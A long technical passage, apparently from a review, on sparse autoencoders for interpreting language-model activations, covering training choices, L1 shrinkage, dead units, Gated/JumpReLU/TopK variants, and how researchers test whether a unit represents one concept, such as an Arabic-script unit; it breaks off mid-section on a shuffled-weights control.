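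The cosine shows that the encoder and decoder vectors separate when training allows it, but it does not measure how much an autoencoder loses when they are tied. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying did not reduce performance on residual streams. On MLP layers they found some loss, and separate matrices kept more units alive. The case for separate weights is therefore strongest for MLP layers, which Bricken and colleagues and Nanda studied.

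### Why the encoder makes only one pass

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every vector. A typical algorithm starts with all activations at zero, adjusts them to reduce the error, sets the small ones back to zero, and repeats until they stop changing. An autoencoder replaces this procedure with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortised inference, because the trained encoder is reused for every vector.

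Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods before settling on the autoencoder. They wanted a method that scales, because they thought that finding the features of a model trained on varied text would take billions of vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the transformer itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and a transformer layer does not perform it. Each unit of the encoder has the same form as an MLP neuron, so it should detect roughly the features that such a neuron could.

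The match is only rough. In the one-layer model, no later neurons read the MLP activations. In a deep model, several later layers together could extract a feature that a single neuron could not.

A one-pass encoder can also miss the best code. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the triangle example are both present at strength 1, so the vector is (0.5, 0.87) after subtracting the decoder bias. The encoder produces the code (0.4, 0.4, 0), with a loss of 0.26, while the best code is (0.8, 0.8, 0), with a loss of 0.18. The difference between the encoder's result and an exact solver's is called the amortisation gap.

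Better weights could let the encoder handle this vector correctly, but no single set of weights works for every vector. Ignoring shrinkage, unit 1 should have an activation of 1 whenever feature 1 is present at strength 1, whether it is alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3. These three cases are points in the plane that do not lie on one line. A weighted sum plus a constant that equals 1 at three such points equals 1 everywhere, so the unit would also be on when feature 1 was absent. An encoder with one more layer of neurons could handle all the cases.

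*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves this limit in general. It also measures the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, the codes from iterative sparse coding matched the true ones over 10 per cent better than the autoencoder's. The gap between the standard encoder and a deeper one was larger in a test with 1,000 features and 200 dimensions.

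The paper then compared three kinds of dictionary trained on a layer of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 units. The first used the standard encoder, the second an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and the third iterative sparse coding. The deeper encoder reconstructed activations slightly better than the standard one and used fewer active units, 31 per token instead of 36. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 units of each kind, and a second copy used each description to predict which new examples would activate the unit. The median F1 score, which is lowered by both missed examples and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for each of the others. The sparse coding was not well tuned, so its score may be too low.

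The paper concludes that restricting the encoder to one layer is too cautious, since transformers produce their activations through many rounds of computation. This addresses the fear that stronger encoders would find unnatural features, but it only partly addresses Bricken and colleagues' concern about what the transformer can read from its activations. A unit can be easy to describe even if no later part of the model uses it.

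A better encoder may also bring little benefit if the dictionary is wrong, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found on artificial data. More training data did not help their autoencoders either, but it did help a classical method that alternates between solving for codes and updating the dictionary. In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, that method's correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. With 5,000 features, however, it also learned poor directions.

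On real activations, the differences between methods were small. Simple classifiers trained to sort texts using the codes for a layer of the model Gemma-2-2B had an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent with the classical method and 94.6 per cent with a TopK autoencoder. Classifiers trained on the raw activations averaged 95.6 per cent. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which stronger algorithms could handle tens of millions of units, as autoencoders already do.

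### The training recipe

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile and saved the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each. This gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers, which they shuffled so that each batch mixed many passages. They trained each autoencoder for one million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, about 8.2 billion vectors in all, without using any vector twice.

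A/1, the autoencoder with the main dictionary of 4,096 units, has about 4.2 million parameters, made up of 2 × 512 × 4,096 weights in its two matrices plus the biases. The MLP layer it was trained on has only about 131,000 weights, because the model's residual stream has just 128 dimensions. The autoencoder's parameter count rises quickly for larger models. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 units per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

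The early experiments differed widely in scale.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP layer, 512 neurons | Mainly residual streams, 512 or 1,024 dimensions | MLP layer, 2,048 neurons |
| Training vectors | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million | 2 billion |
| Units | 512 to 131,072 | 0.5 to 8 per dimension | 16,384 |
| Weights | Separate | Tied | Separate |

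Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single GPU, while Nanda's training run took about 12 hours. Bricken and colleagues thought training on more data was worthwhile because it made the units seem "sharper" and easier to interpret. They also found that lower learning rates (smaller training steps) worked better if training ran for long enough.

Much of this advice comes from experience, and Bricken and colleagues did not test each choice rigorously. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports experiments on the model Nanda used, with results judged by sparsity and by how well the transformer predicted text from the reconstructions. It ranks the number of units as the most important choice, followed by resetting dead units. Shuffling comes last and may not matter.

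Nanda also questioned whether the MLP activations were the right vectors to train on. The 2,048 neurons in that model write to a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the activation space's dimensions cannot affect the output. The same fraction holds for Bricken and colleagues' model. The squared error weights errors in those dimensions as heavily as errors in any others, so some units may represent activity that has no effect on the model. Nanda suggested training on the output of the MLP layer instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller.

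### Choosing λ and the number of units

The training loss cannot be used to choose λ. Any code with an active unit has a higher loss when λ is higher, so the minimum would always be at λ = 0, where there is no penalty to encourage sparsity. Bricken and colleagues tried using the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data instead, but this did not work because some runs with hundreds of active units per token scored better than much sparser ones.

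In "Towards Monosemanticity", Bricken et al. combined several signs to judge whether training was working. They read examples to see whether the units made sense, checked the reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy data with known features. They also plotted how often each unit was active. In many runs the units fell into two groups, and nearly all the units in the more frequently active group were interpretable, while almost none in the rarely active group were. They therefore used the number of units in the first group as a quick measure of progress. Very high values of the L1 coefficient λ are easy to rule out because they stop most units from activating, as happened to almost every unit in Nanda's first attempts.

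Choosing λ between these extremes involves a trade-off. Anthropic published results for three values of λ, using dictionaries of 131,072 units and activations scaled so that values of λ are roughly comparable across models. The last column gives the share of the layer's benefit to next-token prediction that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

| Activations | λ | Active units per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
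|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

These numbers don't determine a single correct value. Anthropic used 5 as its default and said it ultimately picked the values whose units were most useful for later analysis. The number of active units is also an unreliable guide. In one case, training for twice as long with half as many units changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1 per cent but cut the number of active units by 30 per cent.

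Cunningham and colleagues also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no point at which accuracy suddenly fell. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues instead that there is a correct number of active units. If too few are active, units combine features that tend to occur together, because this improves the reconstruction, and if too many are active, units mix features in other ways. A smooth curve does not rule this out, since mixing features can lower reconstruction error while making the dictionary wrong. The paper proposes a measure that finds the correct number in toy models. In language models, the number it gives agrees with the one at which individual units classify texts best.

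Some newer autoencoders set sparsity without an L1 penalty. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the L1 loss as the standard form in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, but they trained their own dictionaries for the Qwen3 models with a penalty on the number of active units and a target of 80 or 160 per token. The experimenter still has to choose this target.

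There is also no settled way to choose the number of units. As Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, they kept finding more units and rarer ones, even at 131,072, which suggested that they had not exhausted the features of a one-layer model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues fixed λ at 5 and looked for the dictionary size and training time that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The best values of both grew roughly as powers of the computing budget, with the number of units growing somewhat faster. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units and used this analysis to set the training time for the largest. Low losses at this λ tended to accompany interpretable units, but they had "little confidence" that the loss was an optimal measure.

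## How the penalty distorts the result, and the remedies

An L1 penalty increases with the strength of a unit's activation, but sparsity only requires penalising whether the unit is active. Penalising strength makes activations too low. Units can also become permanently inactive during training, and the directions can be worse than those from other methods.

### Shrinkage

When a unit with exactly the right direction is active alone, the penalty lowers its activation by λ/2, and a feature weaker than that threshold leaves the unit off. With the error averaged over n entries, as in the loss of Bricken and colleagues, the reduction and the threshold are both n times larger, so a feature of strength g produces an activation of

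a = g − λn/2

The penalty reduces every feature's strength by the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share. With n = 512 and λ = 0.002, the reduction is 0.512. A feature of strength 5 keeps about 90 per cent of its strength, a feature of strength 1 keeps 49 per cent, and a feature of strength 0.5 disappears. How often a feature occurs does not change the reduction, because frequency multiplies both terms of the loss equally.

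This result assumes that the encoder can produce any activation, that the biases do not compensate for the shrinkage, and that no other active unit overlaps with this one. The last assumption is the least realistic. If two units are active and their directions have a dot product of c, each activation falls by (λ/2)/(1 + c), when the squared error is summed rather than averaged. This reduction is twice that of an isolated unit when c = −0.5, as in the triangle, and a third smaller when c = 0.5. Adding the same constant back to every activation would therefore not undo shrinkage exactly, and it could not restore features that had fallen below the threshold.

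Statisticians already knew this effect from the LASSO. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with pointing out that it also occurs in sparse autoencoders. Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders with 2,048 units on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers, using the values of n and λ above. The reconstructions averaged 84 to 89 per cent of the input's length in five layers, and were almost as long as the input in the last.

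These percentages probably overstate the shrinkage. A reconstruction that misses part of its input is shorter than the input even when no activation is biased. If the reconstruction captures 80 per cent of the input's squared length and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, its length is √0.8, or 89 per cent, of the input's. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that allows for this. It is the square root of the average squared length of the reconstructions divided by the difference between the average squared length of the inputs and the average squared error. It equals 1 if the reconstructions are unbiased. For L1 autoencoders on a one-layer model, it was below 1 and fell further as λ increased, which shows that some shrinkage remains after the correction.

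Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair their autoencoders after training. They froze the encoder, so that the same units stayed active on each token, and retrained the decoder without the penalty, along with a new scaling factor for each unit. This reduced the squared error by about 9 per cent. Replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the repair reduced this rise by about 24 per cent. The scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6 per cent and the rise in perplexity by 16 per cent. When they retrained the encoder too, the codes became much less sparse.

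The corrections only partly matched the derivation. In the fifth layer, the amount added to a unit's average activation had almost no correlation with the unit's original strength (−0.08), as expected if every unit lost the same amount. But with frequency held constant, the correlation was 0.38. Units that were active more often also needed larger corrections (a correlation of 0.57), which the derivation had not predicted. Wright and Sharkey describe another effect that does depend on frequency. Interference from other features makes a unit's readings noisy, and noise lowers a fitted coefficient. However, this should affect rare features most, and retraining the decoder cannot fix it, so it does not explain why the frequent units needed larger corrections.

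### Dead units and resampling

A unit that is off on every input stays dead because the ReLU passes no gradient to its encoder weights. The L1 penalty makes dead units more likely because it pushes a unit's activation down whenever the unit is active, and training pushes the activation back up only when that improves the reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead units depended on the optimiser and tended to rise with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training. They revived dead units by resampling them:

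1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the units that have not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead unit, draw a vector with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the unit's new direction.
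5. Point the unit's encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length for live units, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for all the weights that have changed.

The new units initially point toward the vectors that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. Their encoder rows are short, so their first activations are weak and disturb the rest of the network less. Even so, the loss jumped after each round of resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

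In the main dictionary, A/1, 168 of the 4,096 units were still dead at the end of training, and another 292 were almost never active. In another dictionary from the same study, the almost never active units were active on roughly one token in ten million. More of these units died with longer training, so counting only dead units understates how much of a dictionary is wasted. Nanda's replication had no dead units, but more than half of its units were almost never active. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

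When Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead units grew with the size of the dictionary. It was about 2 per cent with 1 million units, 35 per cent with 4 million and 65 per cent with 34 million, which left only about 12 million live units in the largest dictionary. They counted a unit as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A unit that is active once in 20 million tokens would have a 60 per cent chance of being counted as dead, so some of the "dead" units may just have been rarely active.

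### Is the L1 problem itself unstable?

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that dead units follow from the L1 problem itself, and are not just an accident of training, as resampling assumes. Their reason is that the best code can change sharply when the activation vector x changes only a little. If two directions are 10 degrees apart and the penalty is negligible, turning x from the first direction to the second moves it by 0.17. The code goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, which is about eight times as far. With perpendicular directions, the two distances would be equal.

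A one-layer encoder needs large weights to follow such steep changes. On this account, gradient descent keeps the weights too small, and training instead pushes below zero the units it cannot fit, and they stay there.

The proposed remedy, called an adaptive elastic net, replaces the L1 penalty with

λ₁(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) + λ₂(f₁² + f₂² + …)

The squared term guarantees that when x changes, the best code moves at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as far. The weights w_i are meant to reduce shrinkage. They depend on a running average of each unit's activation, so the penalty rate is lower for units with a higher average.

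Chaudhry and colleagues compared this method mainly with TopK autoencoders. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Model | Active units per token | Dead units, TopK | Dead units, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
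| Pythia-70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The elastic net usually leaves fewer dead units, but its reconstructions are worse, and much worse on Llama. None of these autoencoders used resampling or the extra training losses that normally accompany TopK, so the comparison does not show how the elastic net would do against TopK in practice.

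The results are also weak evidence for the explanation. TopK has no L1 penalty, so its dead units cannot come from an instability in the L1 problem. The squared term was very small in the Llama experiments, with λ₂ = 0.0001. At that value, the guarantee only limits the code to moving at most 35 times as far as x, and in the example with two directions, the squared term would lower the factor of eight by only about 1 per cent. The running averages may therefore account for most of the effect. Chaudhry and colleagues say that the weights penalise highly active units more and so spread activity across the dictionary, but their formula gives those units the lowest weights.

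Another explanation starts before training. In some models, the activation vectors share a large constant offset. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a unit whose random initial encoder row points away from this offset will have a negative sum on every input. They calculate that, in a sample of 100,000 vectors, the share of ReLU units that are dead at the start should be

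Φ(−4.26/r)

where r is the size of the mean activation vector relative to the spread around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is practically zero at r = 1, about 39 per cent at r = 15 and never more than half. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, r had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of ReLU units dead at the start.

The offset also affects TopK, because the units most closely aligned with it are selected on every input. On the protein model AlphaFold3, 98 per cent of TopK units were dead at the start, and subtracting the mean from every vector reduced this to below 5 per cent.

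This is good evidence about protein and vision models, but it explains less about the language models discussed here. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead units on every language model they tried. Bricken and colleagues also started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the data, which removes most of any offset. The formula for ReLU units does not depend on how many units there are, so an offset alone cannot explain why the share of dead units in Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 2 to 65 per cent on the same layer. For very large dictionaries, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that training may be too short for the features that highly specialised units could represent to appear.

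### Separating the choice of units from their strength

In a ReLU encoder, one number determines both whether a unit is active and how strongly. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 1 when its feature is present and up to 0.3, because of interference, when it is absent. A bias of −0.3 removes the false activations but lowers the true one to 0.7. This underestimate would occur even without an L1 penalty, as long as the code had to be sparse. The main alternatives to the standard encoder all determine these two things separately.

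In the table, z_i is the weighted sum in unit i's encoder, including any bias.

| Type | Activation f_i | Sparsity term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU(z_i) | λ times the sum of the activations |
| Gated | ReLU(m_i) if z_i > 0, otherwise 0 | λ times the sum of ReLU(z_i) |
| JumpReLU | z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0 | λ times the number of active units |
| TopK | z_i if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | None |

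In a Gated autoencoder, z_i only opens or closes the gate, and a second number, m_i, gives the strength. To save parameters, both use the same encoder row, but m_i has its own scale and bias. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer lowers the strengths directly. But a gate that is either open or closed gives no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a third term to the loss, the squared error of a reconstruction made from the gate values ReLU(z_i). This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values don't affect the directions. Performance fell when they unfroze the copy.

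Their tests covered a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, the Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active units as L1 autoencoders to recover the same share of the language model's performance. The Gated autoencoders' reconstructions also showed almost no shrinkage. Training a Gated autoencoder takes up to 50 per cent more computation, so the L1 autoencoders in the comparison had 50 per cent more units to compensate. Some of the gain might be available with less computation, since L1 autoencoders tend to have many very weak activations that one could delete after training. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then deleting the small activations sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

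Fixing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and bias for the strengths. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder remained. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on L1 and TopK autoencoders. They fixed the decoder and the set of active units, then solved for the activations with the lowest squared error. In the L1 autoencoders, the solved activations were higher on average than the encoder's own, as expected from shrinkage, while the TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. The correction again closed only part of the gap to TopK. The L1 penalty must therefore also lead to worse directions or a worse choice of units.

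JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold, θ_i. In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the unit's full activation of 1 unchanged. A Gated autoencoder that shares its encoder rows has the same kind of activation function, so the two differ mainly in training. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0, the number of active units. This penalty is the same for strong and weak activations, so it does not shrink the strong ones.

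L0 changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient on any single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold. A slight increase in θ_i switches the unit off on inputs where z_i was just above the threshold. On each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error changes. The training method estimates the net effect on the loss from inputs where z_i lies in a narrow window around the threshold, then moves θ_i in the direction that lowers the loss. All the other weights are trained only on the reconstruction error.

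TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on images, has no threshold to learn and no λ to tune. The experimenter sets k, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Every token gets k active units, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues consider a likely weakness. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so k is only the average number of active units per token.

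In tests on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 units, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity, and better than Gated ones. Raters who did not know which autoencoder a unit came from found units from all three types about equally easy to interpret. In the earlier comparison with L1, Gated units scored slightly higher for interpretability, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06). The improvements in reconstruction are thus much better established than any improvement in interpretability.

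### What has replaced L1, and what remains

Large public collections of autoencoders have moved away from the L1 penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe ReLU with L1 as initial work and use JumpReLU for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They penalise the squared difference between the number of active units and a target. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that they also train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, which helps reduce absorption, where a specific unit takes over a general unit's contribution. He and colleagues also penalise the number of active units when training their Qwen3 dictionaries.

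In research papers, plain L1 is now used mostly as a baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard ReLU autoencoders with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested variant, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains L1 versions on Llama 3.1 8B for a similar comparison. Such comparisons can be unfair if the autoencoders differ in sparsity. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv3, one of the L1 autoencoders had about 151 active units per image patch, while the TopK versions had 16 or 32.

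L1 is also still used alongside newer methods. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds an L1 term to the loss of TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders for image models. Since these methods already fix the number of active units, the extra term can do little to increase sparsity and may bring shrinkage back.

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders largely solve shrinkage, but they do not by themselves prevent dead units. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of TopK units died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in a 16-million-unit dictionary for GPT-4 by starting each encoder row as a copy of the unit's direction and by adding an extra loss that trained dead units to reconstruct the error left by live ones. Researchers still use such a loss, for example in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), but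 it is not always enough. Simon and colleagues used it and still had at least 75 per cent dead units on the protein and vision models where the problem was worst. JumpReLU, however, had few dead units on Gemma 2 9B without resampling.

TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders produce more units that are active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated autoencoders do, and these units tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of the units in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. An L0 penalty is the same for each active unit, however often that unit is active, so McDougall and colleagues added a separate penalty for units that are active too often.

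Better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not guarantee a better dictionary either. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with one active unit per token, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each one but would explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can score well on reconstruction, and even on standard interpretability tests, without capturing meaningful structure. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were still not adequately monosemantic.

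## What shows that a direction stands for one concept

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain units that nobody can interpret. To find out what a unit stands for, researchers propose a concept, such as Arabic script, and compare the unit's activations with the places where the concept occurs in a text.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A unit may be active where the concept is absent, or inactive where it is present. Specificity is the share of the unit's active tokens that belong to the concept, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the unit is active. Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall, and medical statisticians use "specificity" in another sense. A unit that was active on only one Arabic word would have perfect specificity for Arabic script but almost no sensitivity. Polysemantic units lack specificity,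 so Bricken and colleagues focused more on specificity than on sensitivity.

Reading the texts that activate a unit most strongly can mislead, although it is the quickest way to guess the unit's concept. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 tokens. The 100 strongest activations are all in chemistry texts, and the other 900 are spread over recipes, football reports and computer code. Anyone who reads only the top 20 examples will call it a chemistry unit, although its specificity for chemistry is 10 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in this way. The top examples also can't be used to measure sensitivity, because they include only texts on which the unit is active.

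### The Arabic-script unit

Bricken and colleagues tested a unit for Arabic script, A/1/3450 (unit 3450 of dictionary A/1), in particular detail. A program can detect Arabic characters because they have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For each token, the program estimated how many times more likely the string ending there would be in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. For a string of only Arabic characters, this ratio is one divided by the share of Arabic script in the data, or about 770. If the string contains any other character, the ratio is practically zero.

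Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which unit A/1/3450 is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the unit is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Even 25 per cent is about 190 times the base rate, but most of the unit's weakest activations are on other tokens. Some of those tokens may be misclassified, because the detector counts punctuation shared between scripts as non-Arabic. The weak activations also matter less to the model's output, because in a one-layer transformer a unit's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by the unit's activation, Arabic script accounted for most of the total.

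Unit A/1/3450 is less sensitive than it is specific, because other units respond to some Arabic script in its place. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and A/1/3134 was active on all five. The transformer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 is active only on the second token, and A/1/3399 is active on the first.

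Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the unit's activation and the detector's score was 0.74. If both were either on or off, the correlation for such a rare concept would be close to the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. With a specificity of 81 per cent, a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68 per cent. Activations vary in strength, so this sensitivity figure is only a rough estimate.

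Bricken and colleagues then looked at the unit's effect on the model's predictions. They multiplied its direction by the weights that lead from the MLP layer to the logits. The result was near zero for most tokens but much higher for a small, separate group of Arabic characters or the first halves of Arabic characters. To check this on real text, they ablated the unit by subtracting its contribution from the activation vectors, then ran the rest of the model. The model became worse at predicting Arabic text and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use, such as the full stop. The effects were larger where the unit had been more active.

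They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the unit at the highest activation they had observed. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing the count. The autoencoder had seen only MLP activations, so its training did not reward directions for having sensible effects on the output. The agreement between what activates the unit and what it makes the model predict is therefore separate evidence for the interpretation. Examining single neurons would not have revealed the concept, and a dictionary for a second model contained a similar unit.

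Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on three more units. The correlation with a detector was 0.80 for a DNA unit, 0.55 for a Hebrew unit and 0.38 for a base64 unit. A low correlation can be partly due to errors by the detector. The base64 detector also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have a unit of their own. The DNA detector misses sequences that contain spaces, and in nearly all the examples where it disagreed with the unit, the text was DNA.

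These four units show that units specific to one concept exist, but not how common they are. Bricken and colleagues chose them because their concepts are easy to detect, and acknowledge that it would be hard to write a program that recognises, for example, text about fantasy games.

### Rating ordinary units by hand

To judge more typical units, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random selection of units and neurons without being told which was which. The researchers divided the range from zero to each one's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. For each unit or neuron, Jermyn formed one interpretation from all the intervals and then scored intervals separately against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units and neurons.

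The rubric gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely, and up to 3 for how specific it was. If some of the tokens made more likely did not fit, the rubric gave 1 more point when the unit's effect on them was clearly smaller than its effect on the others. This point could not be combined with full marks for that criterion, so the maximum was 14.

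The median score was 12 for units and 0 for neurons. A score of 12 meant a confident, specific interpretation that also explained the unit's effect on the logits, and a 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. Among units, intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than those with weaker ones. One possible reason is that a unit's direction is at a slight angle to the feature it should represent, so other features activate it weakly.

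The gap between scores of 12 and 0 is too large for small errors of judgement to explain, but all the scores came from a single rater who had worked on the project. The 412 scores are also not all independent, because intervals from the same unit share an interpretation. The researchers had already excluded 460 units that were dead or almost never active, about 11 per cent of the dictionary, so the result for the typical unit describes only the units that remained.

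### Letting a language model write and test descriptions

Hand rating is too slow for thousands of units, so Bricken and colleagues adapted an automated method that researchers at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. A language model describes a unit from examples, then, in a new conversation, uses only that description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score.

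In their version, the language model Claude 2 received 49 examples per unit. Most came from across the range of activations, five were random, and ten contained the unit's most activating tokens in other contexts. Without these last ten, "the word 'the'" might pass as a good description of a unit that is active on "the" only in texts about machine learning. Claude then predicted activations from 0 to 9 for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the real activations, which is 1 if the two are in exactly the same order.

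Units scored clearly higher than neurons, in agreement with Jermyn's ratings, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. Bricken and colleagues also weighted the examples to represent ordinary text. Because units are rarely active, nearly all the weight then went to random text. There, a description could score well by implying that the unit was almost always off, and wrongly predicting activity even a few times lowered its score sharply. Many units that had scored well fell close to zero.

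Another test used the logits. Claude saw a unit's description and 100 tokens, half of them random and half from those the unit made most likely, and judged whether each could plausibly come next. Its average accuracy was 74 per cent for units and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude had not used any of these tokens to write the descriptions.

Cunningham and colleagues used the OpenAI method on residual streams, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. They scored 150 of their units and 150 directions of each of four other kinds: individual dimensions of the stream, random directions, components from principal component analysis (PCA), and components from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent. In early layers, the units scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored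 about the same as the ICA components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or that the test may be unfair to them. Late units may be easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see, and language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token. In the last layer they found a unit that helps to predict a closing bracket, so at least some late units are interpretable. But the comparison does not prove that autoencoders have an advantage in the layers closest to the output.

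Averages also hide large differences between units. These are the first five units in the dictionary for layer 1, in arbitrary order.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
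| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

A description of a unit can be clear but inaccurate, and even a fairly accurate one can describe a unit that mixes several things. For example, "legal terms and court case references" predicted its unit's activations poorly, while the description with the highest score was for a unit that responds to some names as well as to the number 5.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

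High scores might come from patterns in the text and not from anything the transformer has learned, since some of those patterns could appear in the activations of a network that had learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained transformer, which kept the same individual weights but put them in an arrangement that computes nothing useful. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

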